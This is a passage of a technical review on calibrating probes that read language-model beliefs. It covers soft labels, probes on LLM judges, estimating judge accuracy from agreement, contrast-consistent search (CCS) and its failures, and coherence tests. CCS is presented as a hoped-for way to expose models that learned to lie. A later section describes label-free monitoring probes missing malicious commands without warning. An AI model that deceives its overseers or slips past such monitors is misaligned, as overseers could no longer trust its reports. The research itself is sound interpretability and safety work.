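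"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer, item by item. Its strictest measure, DistCE, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no question, an output of 0.9 where 70% of people say yes has an error of 0.2. This measure needs no bins and shows how rescaling changes individual predictions. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. It made the worst errors less common, but it also worsened some predictions that had matched people's answers almost exactly.

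The drawback is that each statement needs many answers. If 70% of people would call a statement true, the share who do so in a sample of five has a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.05 in a sample of 100. Careless answers are also hard to distinguish from sincere disagreement. If everyone believes a statement is true but one answer in ten is a mistake, 90% of the answers will be "true", the same as if a tenth of people sincerely disagreed.

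*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) applies the same idea to binned calibration by replacing the frequency of true statements in each bin with the average of their probabilistic labels. In a simulation where the labels recorded only which answer was more probable, a predictor with exactly the right probabilities had an ECE of 0.115, with both 500 and 10,000 examples. Leznik also argues, mistakenly, that ECE favours overconfident predictors when the labels are real outcomes. If 51% of the statements scored 0.51 are true, their bin adds nothing to the ECE, whichever statements those are.

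The lasting error comes from rounding the share of people who call a statement true up to 1 or down to 0. Researchers can easily avoid it by labeling each statement with the answer of one randomly chosen person. About 70% of the statements that 70% of people call true will then have the label "true", and a probe that gives them a probability of 0.7 will look calibrated.

Such a probe predicts what a randomly chosen person would say. If 40% of people hold a misconception, the probe's calibrated output is 0.4, even though the statement is false and the model may firmly disbelieve it. So when a question has a right answer, the share of annotators who agree with a statement measures neither its truth nor the model's belief. That share may be the only fact left to predict if there is no right answer, but belief labels could still make sense, since people can hold firm beliefs about such questions.

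### Probes on models that act as judges

Companies often use one language model to grade the output of others. A judge model reads a question and two responses, writes out its reasoning and picks one as better. Sometimes one response is objectively better, such as when only one solves an equation correctly, but sometimes the only standard is which response a person preferred. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict would be right by either standard.

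Each probe is linear and takes as input the judge's middle-layer activations at the last token of its output. The researchers clipped the probe's output to between 0 and 1 instead of applying the logistic function. They trained the probe to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts. Half were about correctness in areas such as mathematics, science and coding, and half were about which chatbot responses people preferred.

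They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten repeated attempts that gave the most common verdict. The table gives the ECE for two of their judges. The probes had seen no examples from the JudgeBench and RewardBench tests.

| Test | Judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten attempts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
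| Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Preference | Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Preference | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

In the main comparison of six judges, the probe was the best calibrated method for all six on correctness and for the four Llama judges on preferences. For the two Qwen judges, the repeated attempts did slightly better on preferences but used about ten times as much compute. The probe's error was larger on preferences than on correctness for five of the six judges.

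For preferences, a calibrated probability can reflect disagreement among people as well as the judge's errors. If 70% of people prefer the response the judge picked, and the label records one person's choice, the verdict counts as right 70% of the time and the calibrated output is 0.7. The calibrated output is also 0.7 for a group of verdicts where people all agree and the judge is wrong 30% of the time. A better judge would help in the second case but not in the first. Radharapu and colleagues want calibrated confidence to reveal where people disagree, but one choice per pair isn't enough to tell these two cases apart. Collecting several people's choices on each pair could show which case applies.

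The probe's advantage is also narrower than it looks in the table. On JudgeBench, the probe on Llama 70B had about half the ECE of stated confidence, but their AUROCs were 0.581 and 0.580, so both were poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The probe's scores were only better scaled. As with the forecasting model, rescaling the stated confidence with the probe's training labels might have removed most of the difference in ECE.

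On RewardBench, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for all six judges. The test is easy, with Qwen 32B right 94% of the time, compared with 67% on preferences. The probes' outputs were too low, while stated confidence, which is high on nearly every test, happened to fit. An underconfident probe is still miscalibrated, even if caution is desirable where mistakes have serious consequences, as Radharapu and colleagues argue. The failure looks like the change of base rate described in the previous section. Changing the probe's training loss for Qwen 32B could reduce the ECE on RewardBench from 0.148 to 0.047, but it raised the ECE on JudgeBench from 0.084 to 0.194, so neither loss suited both tests.

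### Pseudo-labels from one known group

Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work where nobody has the right verdicts. Statisticians have found ways to check calibration without individual labels, but these methods need other information.

*Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (Wadekar and Soloff, 2026) considers researchers who run thousands of statistical tests, each for a different effect, and never learn which effects are real. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the effect doesn't exist. For effects that don't exist, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 tested effects don't exist. About 80 of those 8,000 will have p-values below 0.01. If 400 p-values in total are below 0.01, roughly 20% of them belong to effects that don't exist, although nobody can tell which.

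Wadekar and Soloff give each test a pseudo-label that ordinary calibration methods can use in place of a true label. The pseudo-label is the gap between the test's p-value and the next smaller one, multiplied by the estimated number of effects that don't exist. A single pseudo-label is very noisy and can exceed 1, but the average over a large group estimates the share of nonexistent effects in that group. Plotting these averages against the stated probabilities gives a reliability diagram, and isotonic regression can use the pseudo-labels to rescale the probabilities. Applying the method to published results from psychology and neuroscience, Wadekar and Soloff found that the q-value, a popular measure of error, can be severely miscalibrated.

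To do the same for a belief probe, researchers would need to know how its scores are distributed among the false statements in the unchecked set. No theorem gives that distribution. Researchers could estimate it from checked false statements, but they would have to assume that the scores of false statements are distributed the same way in both sets. The label-shift correction relies on the same assumption.

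*MMIL* (Craig, Keyes and colleagues, 2024) used similar partial knowledge to find leukaemia cells. No cells from healthy people are cancerous, and the researchers assumed that 25% of the cells from patients were. Their method alternated between estimating which cells those were and training a classifier on the estimates. Its average AUROC was 0.751 against a pathologist's labels, compared with 0.945 for a classifier trained on such labels and 0.658 for one trained as if every cell from a patient were cancerous.

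The researchers then added the pathologist's labels for one patient. A classifier trained on that patient's labels alone did better than the combined method. But the combined method did better when they shuffled 25% of those labels to imitate the disagreement between pathologists. Partial knowledge can therefore be more useful than labels from an unreliable expert.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

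Comparing the labels of several fallible judges can also reveal each judge's error rate. Dawid and Skene gave the classic method in 1979, using expectation-maximisation. The method starts from a rough consensus on each item, estimates how often each judge departs from it, recalculates the consensus with more weight on the better judges, and repeats.

A simple case shows why this can work. Three judges, A, B and C, mark statements as true (+1) or false (−1). Each judge is equally accurate on true and false statements, and their errors are independent. Let x be a judge's answer, t the truth and a the judge's accuracy. The product xt is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong, so its average is c = 2a − 1. Nobody can observe t, but it drops out when we multiply two judges' answers, because t² is always 1:

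average of x_A x_B = average of (x_A t)(x_B t) = c_A c_B.

The left-hand side is an agreement score, the share of statements on which A and B agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of statements, A and C on 71%, and B and C on 78%. The scores are then

c_A c_B = 0.48, c_A c_C = 0.42, c_B c_C = 0.56.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c_A² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, so c_A is 0.6. Then c_B is 0.8 and c_C is 0.7. Since a = (1 + c)/2, the accuracies are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85. The equations also hold if all three values of c are negative, with accuracies of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, so we have to assume the judges are better than chance.

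Judge B's answers could now calibrate a probe. B has an error rate of 0.1, so if B marks 82% of the statements scored 0.9 as true, the earlier formula gives a corrected frequency of 0.9. The correction requires B's mistakes to be unrelated to the probe's scores, both among true statements and among false ones.

A judge who is too lenient or too strict has different error rates on true and false statements. Three such judges have six error rates, and the share of true statements is a seventh unknown. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Two judges give only three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in a 1980 paper on medical tests that two judges can be enough if they assess two groups with different shares of positive cases and each judge's error rates are the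 same in both groups. This gives six numbers for six unknowns.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose all three judges are right 80% of the time, but A and B learned from the same textbook and repeat its errors. If their errors were independent, each pair would agree on 68% of statements, a score of 0.36. Instead, A and B agree on 82%, a score of 0.64. The calculation then overrates A and B at 90% accuracy and underrates C at 72.5%.

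A fourth judge, D, can reveal errors that A and B share. If all four judges err independently, their four accuracies determine their six agreement scores, so the score for A and B times the score for C and D equals the score for A and C times the score for B and D. If A and B relied on the same textbook, their shared errors would usually break this equality.

The check fails if every judge depends on the same source, as three probes on one model might. Suppose the model's own view is wrong on 20% of statements, and probes A, B and C read that view correctly 80%, 90% and 85% of the time, with independent errors. The agreement scores are again 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56, and the calculation again gives 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85. But a probe's answer is true only when the probe reads a correct view correctly or misreads a wrong one. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for A, 0.74 for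 B and 0.71 for C. Adding more probes of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because their agreement scores would be fully consistent with one another.

In this example, the inflated figures correctly measure how well each probe reads the model's view, which is what someone seeking belief labels would want. But agreement between the probes can't show that they are all reading a belief. They would agree just as well if they all responded to how familiar a sentence sounds, or to what most people would say about it.

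## Contrast-consistent search: a truth probe trained without labels

Fallible judges can replace truth labels only if their errors are independent, but a rule of logic doesn't require that assumption. A statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false, so their probabilities should add up to 1 whatever the facts are. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this rule to train a truth probe without labels, a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They hoped that such methods would eventually expose models that had learned to lie, such as agents trained to play Diplomacy, a game in which players gain by deceiving one another. Much of the later work on label-free probes builds on CCS or criticises it.

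### How the training works

The researcher first writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but nobody has to know which. The researcher then runs both texts through the model and saves the activations at the last token.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. A probe could satisfy the rule perfectly by giving 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text, without using information about truth. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations by subtracting the "Yes" average from each "Yes" activation and the "No" average from each "No" activation, so that the two groups no longer formed separate clusters.

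They then trained a linear probe of the usual kind. If its outputs for the two texts are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the pair is

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence term, penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 1 and 0 give a loss of 0. To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and an average above 0.5 counts as "yes".

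Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all now very old, and ten datasets covering tasks such as judging film reviews and completing stories. The table gives the averages for five of the models and omits the sixth because it had been trained on most of the datasets. The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy across different wordings of the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Variation with wording |
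|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| The model's answers, balanced | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

Balancing means moving the threshold until half of the model's answers are "yes". Villuri and colleagues later used the same correction on logical arguments. It closes about half of the gap between the model's own answers and CCS. The remaining gap is modest, but it showed that a probe trained without labels could beat the model's answers.

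Another test began the prompt with absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955. The accuracy of balanced answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS appears to have recovered knowledge that the model had stopped expressing, but the model may not have been imitating falsehoods. Burns and colleagues found that it behaved similarly when the added answers were correct, so the unusual prompt itself may have disrupted its answers.

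### An output with no fixed scale

Burns and colleagues described the probe's outputs as probabilities but listed calibrating them as future work. The loss gives no reason to expect calibration. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to one statement and 0.3 to its negation, and we replace each output p with

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This turns 0.7 into 0.84 and 0.3 into 0.16, which still add up to 1. The formula squares the odds, or equivalently doubles the sum z inside the probe. Applying it again gives 0.97 and 0.03, and a third time gives 0.999 and 0.001. The consistency term is zero for all of these pairs. It also stays zero under any other distortion that is symmetric about 0.5, meaning that if it changes p into q, it changes 1 − p into 1 − q.

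The confidence term does distinguish between these pairs, but it is lowest for the most extreme one, falling from 0.09 for the original pair to 0.024 after one doubling and 0.001 after two. Even if the model's degree of belief is 0.7, training still pushes the probe towards 1. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the CCS loss, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper score. A proper score would need truth labels.

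The outputs don't always reach 0 and 1, because larger sums raise the loss on some pairs. If the probe gives 0.7 to both a statement and its negation, the loss is 0.65, and doubling the sums raises it to 1.19. The scale that training settles on therefore depends partly on how many pairs in the dataset the probe fails to put on opposite sides of 0.5, so it can't show how strongly the model believes any one statement. The original loss also penalizes totals above 1 more than totals below 1. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.40, while 0.4 and 0.4 give only 0.20, although both totals are 0.2 away from 1.

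In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) found that a CCS probe's outputs can be a misleading guide to its accuracy. They trained probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, the encoder, which reads the question, and the decoder, which produces the answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. Other CCS probes worked well even though nearly all their outputs were close to 0.5. A probe's answer depends only on whether p⁺ is larger than p⁻, so accuracy doesn't test the scale of the outputs. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities.

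### Which end means true

The loss also stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1 and each is replaced with one minus itself, because this only swaps them. A probe that gives true statements 0.9 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1.

In their tests, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose whichever of a probe's two readings was more accurate. This choice adds only one bit of information, but it means that no probe can score below 50%. Fry and colleagues used the same rule and found that probes pointing in random directions averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes trained with labels. They concluded that most of CCS's success came from the paired data rather than from its loss function.

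In principle, logic can also determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the groups correspond to truth, any two statements from different groups consist of one true statement and one false one. Joining them with "and" should then give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one. Burns and colleagues suggested this check, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used "and" statements to make CCS fully unsupervised. A few undisputed facts could identify the true group more simply, because this step needs only enough labels to choose between two options.

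### Many features satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few properties other than truth would behave consistently under negation. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. If a question has the property, the probe gives 1 to its "Yes" text and 0 to its "No" text, and otherwise it does the reverse. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that, under a symmetric version of the loss, any probe can be turned into one with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way we like.

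The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. But a linear probe with thousands of activations as input and only a few hundred training pairs can usually sort those pairs in almost any way. Farquhar and colleagues ran several experiments to see which of these solutions training finds.

In the simplest experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They ended half the prompts with the word "banana" and the rest with "shed". Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned to separate "banana" from "shed" perfectly, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

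This result is puzzling at first because both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detected "banana" would give them equal outputs and have a high loss. According to the discussion of a commentary by Farquhar and colleagues, the probe had learned a combination, giving a high output if "positive" appeared with "banana" or "negative" with "shed". Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts, but not this combination.

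A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion to each review, attributed to a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion itself, since checking whether two words in the prompt matched would have given the same outputs. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then reproduced Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics.

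Natural changes of wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the probes did better when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. Without labels, a researcher has no principled way to decide which prompt brings out what the model knows.

Burns answered this kind of objection by arguing that even if several features satisfy the loss, there may be few enough for researchers to list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and these beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. They also looked for direct evidence that CCS recovers the mistaken beliefs of people with a particular political stance, but found mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. All but one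 of them still put the probability of their hypothesis at about 90% to 95%, and the other put it at 75%. The number of belief-like features in a model is an open question, but the burden of proof is on anyone who interprets a low loss as evidence of belief.

### Failures on plain negations

Herrmann and Levinstein reached a similar conclusion using simple sentences. Alongside their tests of supervised probes on negations, they trained CCS on LLaMA-30B's activations for pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004, close to the minimum. Losses that low imply an average confidence of at least 0.93, but the probes' accuracy was only 53% to 56%. Some non-linear probes had learned which sentence contained the negation, although normalisation was supposed to hide this.

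They also give a general reason why consistency can't isolate truth. For any statement, the probability that it is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is 1. A probe that detected "true and widely believed" could therefore be perfectly consistent. The same holds for any other property in place of "widely believed".

Bao and colleagues' reply that failures on negation come mainly from weaker models may also apply here. But all four types of probe they tested used labels, so their results don't show that CCS would find the truth direction in a stronger model. Burns and colleagues themselves warned that CCS needs a model that can judge whether a text is true and does so while reading it. In a 2023 post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger defended the research direction as promising, partly because a label-free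 method may be less likely to recover only what a human would say. He thought, though, that people had read too much into the first results.

### Why CCS finds prominent features

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) traced much of this behaviour to the confidence term, which was meant to prevent a trivial solution. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one term removed at a time. On five datasets where the full method was 87% to 100% accurate, the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. The consistency term, based on the rule that probabilities add up to 1, had motivated the method, but alone it gave only 60% to 70%.

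To give outputs near 0 or 1, a probe needs a direction along which the activations lie far from the centre, so the confidence term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps the probe find truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the paired texts. If Alice's opinion is more prominent, the probe is likely to find that instead.

Schouten and Bloem proposed judging consistency relative to this variation. For each direction, they compare how much the individual activations vary with how much the sum of each pair varies. If the two texts are opposites on the property a direction encodes, the paired values cancel and the sums vary little. They find the directions with the strongest cancellation by solving an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that ranks the directions and doesn't depend on random starting weights. The best direction usually had about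 the same accuracy as CCS.

The ranked list of directions can also show whether the data contain more than one contrast. One direction clearly stood out on a set of product reviews, but two did on COPA, a test of everyday causes and effects, where CCS was close to chance. Schouten and Bloem read the COPA examples with the most extreme values on the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, it separated guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious, regardless of which was the likelier result of serving dinner. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time. Finding two prominent directions is a useful warning that requires no labels, but the researchers still needed labels to confirm that the second was the one related to truth. The directions also have no natural scale, so they would need calibrating just as CCS does.

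### Adding an "uncertain" class

CCS pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1, so it has no good way to indicate that a model is unsure. *Does It Know?* introduces Uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), which also uses only unlabelled data but sorts statements into true, false and uncertain. Across a range of models and tasks, UCCS was more accurate when the statements it marked as uncertain were excluded, so the uncertain class helps identify where the probe is likely to be wrong.

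This makes UCCS useful for deciding which answers to trust, but its three classes don't measure degree of belief. A statement the model is 60% sure of and one it is 80% sure of might both be classed as "uncertain", or only the first might. Higher accuracy on the statements not classed as uncertain shows only that the classes are related to truth. Like an output of 0.5, an "uncertain" label may reflect the probe's uncertainty rather than the model's.

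To test uncertainty more directly, the researchers assembled TYMES, a set of dated claims from recent news articles, some of them falsified. Anyone who knows when a model's training data ends can select later events, which the model could not have read about. Knowing that an event came after that date is closer to a label for the model's belief than knowing whether the event happened. However, a model can have good reasons to expect an event it has never read about, as forecasting models do, so a confident output on a later event isn't always an error.

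### Tests on harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. They evaluated CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Some methods used no labels, while others trained a probe on an easy labelled task (comparing numbers) in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks.

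The first difficulty was a prominent distraction. When the prompt for a school maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. Nearly every method sorted political statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. This is stronger evidence than the "banana" experiment, because the political leaning was already in the data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to remedy this. Canavan and colleagues tried it in a smaller set of experiments, and it did not change their conclusions.

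The second difficulty was an unbalanced training set. Burns and colleagues had balanced theirs, which requires labels. If every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS did worse on maths solutions when all the training solutions were correct. But it did at least as well as on balanced data when all the solutions were wrong, which the researchers could not explain. In a task closer to real monitoring, where 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75 for detecting malicious ones. On the larger model, the probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87.

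The third test bears most directly on calibration. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions, which are right or wrong, with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. They wanted extreme scores for the maths and middling scores for the politics. They measured the share of the variance in the combined scores that came from the maths, so 50% would mean both kinds of statement had equally spread-out scores. No label-free method reached 60%, and neither did the methods trained on the easy task, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the average scores were similar, a share of 60% would mean the maths scores were only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones.

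Canavan and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is right if the scores are meant to show whether a question has a definite answer. The scores are harder to judge as measures of belief, because a model could hold firm views on political questions. Some methods may also have reacted to the type of text, since maths solutions and political claims differ so much. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy examples to the CCS loss, helped in some tests but not reliably.

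In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal propose measuring whether a model's internal representations stay consistent when a harmful or safe statement is turned into its opposite. This could expose some faulty probes without labels, though a probe that detects political leaning might well pass. Canavan and colleagues found the failures in their own tests by comparing the scores with known answers. They warn that a label-free probe used to look for illegal actions that people would not notice could fail without any sign until the damage was done.

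## Testing probe outputs against the laws of probability

Contrast-consistent search uses a law of probability to train a probe without labels. Researchers can also train and rescale a probe with labels, then use the laws of probability to test its outputs. Dies and colleagues did this in September 2026 with 12 models that had between 3 billion and 72 billion weights. Their test goes beyond negation by checking how the probe's output for one statement fits with its output for another.

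### A test for "given x, P"

The probe classifies statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words as true, false or neither. Statements in the "neither" class use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so a model should suspend judgement on them. The researchers set aside about a fifth of the labelled statements and used them to fit a logistic regression that converts the probe's three raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

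They then took a statement P that the probe had classified as true and another statement x that it had not classified as false, and combined them as "Given x, P". A second probe estimated whether this combined statement was true, false or neither. Its training labels came from a truth table in which "Given x, P" is neither if x is false, and otherwise has the same label as P.

If all the probabilities come from a single underlying distribution, those for "Given x, P" must stay within four limits:

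true(given x, P) ≤ true(P)

false(given x, P) ≤ false(P)

neither(given x, P) ≥ false(x)

neither(given x, P) ≤ neither(P) + false(x)

The probability that "Given x, P" is true can't exceed the probability of P alone, because under this truth table the statement is true only when P is true and x is not false. This limit holds even when learning x makes P more likely, because Dies and colleagues deliberately don't divide by the probability of the condition, as an ordinary conditional probability would. They proved that if the probabilities respect all four limits, some single distribution fits them.

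For example, suppose the probe gives P probabilities of 0.90 for true, 0.04 for false and 0.06 for neither, and gives x a probability of 0.05 for false. "Given x, P" can then have at most 0.04 for false and at most 0.11 for neither. If the second probe gives "Given x, P" probabilities of 0.80 for true, 0.08 for false and 0.12 for neither, the last two exceed those limits. The researchers measured the root-mean-square change needed to move all nine probabilities to the nearest coherent set. In this example it is 0.014.

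No more than 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and domain. But the distances were small, with medians of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. The example above is therefore about as incoherent as a typical pair of statements about cities, even though the probability of "false" doubles from 0.04 to 0.08.

These distances are weak evidence that the probe reads a belief. Truth labels obey all four limits, so a pair of probes that predicted the labels perfectly would be coherent whatever the model believed. A probe that ignored its input would also have a distance of zero if it gave every individual statement 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and every combined statement 0.35, 0.21 and 0.44. The distance depends on the probe as well as the model. When the researchers replaced their main probe with one based on the differences between class averages, the outputs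 were generally further from coherence.

Dies and colleagues also point out that they tested only one pair at a time, and probabilities that are consistent in pairs can still be inconsistent as a group. Suppose that at most one of three suspects is guilty and a probe gives each of them a 0.5 probability of guilt. These probabilities should add up to no more than 1. Any two of them meet that limit, but all three add up to 1.5.

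### Graded belief stability

The researchers built this test to support a measure they call graded belief stability, which adapts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief. A model might seem equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. But if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. The stability of a belief P is the share of other statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which true(given x, P) stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest "true" probability among the statements the probe classed as true.

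To test whether stability matters for behaviour, they paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of its original answer had moved in either direction.

| Domain | Median distance from coherence | Typical stability | Median extra movement of the less stable belief |
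|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.015 | 0.88 | 0.011 |
| Drugs | 0.052 | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Words | 0.062 | 0.74 | 0.022 |

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The effects were small, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36. With a different way of estimating conditional probabilities, the less stable beliefs moved more in 26 combinations instead of 30. The fairly consistent direction suggests that the probe picks up something related to the model's behaviour.

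This check can't show whether the probe's scale is right, though, because stability depends only on whether one "true" probability is higher than another. If the same increasing function distorted all of these probabilities, each belief would keep its stability score, and beliefs with matching probabilities would still match. Dies and colleagues say that rescaling lets us interpret the outputs as probabilities of the three labels, but doesn't establish that they are the model's own degrees of belief.

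### What incoherence reveals

The most complete test of coherence comes from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using it to evaluate language models. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its opposite, and treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay 1. It would pay 1.30 for both bets, and exactly one would pay out, so it would lose 0.30 whatever the facts were. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every such sure loss if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. Given only the numbers and the logical relations between the statements, a computer can search for the worst sure loss with linear programming. The search would find a sure loss in the example of the three suspects. If it finds none, no other test of coherence can find a fault in the same numbers.

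Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones is also guaranteed to reduce their squared error. If a probe gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Moving to it reduces the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the statement is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. It also brings the probabilities closer to the model's degrees of belief, as long as those are coherent, so it helps with both targets of calibration. But the guaranteed reduction is only the square of the distance moved. At the median distance for words, 0.062, that is less than 0.004 per probability. If a nearly coherent probe still has large errors, this correction isn't guaranteed to remove them.

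Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used incoherence as a warning sign in probabilities that models state in words. Seven recent models read short records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of a claim, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim in each case. The law of total probability connects these answers:

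P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim if careful) + P(careless) × P(claim if careless).

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to obeying it, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the two sides. Potash could calculate the right answer to every question, and within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations were between 0.40 and 0.62). This correlation is partly arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The direct answer was more often the wrong one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the answer calculated from the parts tended to be worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

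A large gap between the two estimates was stronger evidence of error than a small gap was of accuracy. Even when the estimates nearly agreed, the models' direct answers were wrong by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

### How coherence can determine the scale

Under strong assumptions, coherence can show that a probe's numbers are the model's degrees of belief, as well as catch errors. Suppose the model's degrees of belief are coherent, and that whenever the model believes a statement to degree p, the probe reports h(p), where h is continuous and the same for all statements. As the CCS section showed, many distortions still let the probe's numbers for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Requiring the numbers to also add up to 1 across three-way partitions, which are sets of three statements where exactly one is true,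 rules out all of these distortions.

Call the three statements A, B and C, and suppose the model believes A to degree a, B to degree b and C to degree 1 − a − b. If the reports for the partition add up to 1, then

h(a) + h(b) + h(1 − a − b) = 1.

The opposite of C is "A or B", which the model believes to degree a + b. If the reports for these opposites also add up to 1, then

h(a + b) + h(1 − a − b) = 1.

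Subtracting one equation from the other gives

h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b).

Setting a and b to 0 gives h(0) = 2h(0), so h(0) = 0. Since 0 and 1 are the degrees of belief in a pair of opposites, h(0) + h(1) = 1, so h(1) = 1. If we divide a degree of belief of 1 into n equal parts, the reports for those parts must add up to h(1) by the last equation, so n × h(1/n) = 1 and h(1/n) = 1/n. Adding k of these parts gives h(k/n) = k/n. Because h is continuous, it follows that h(p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

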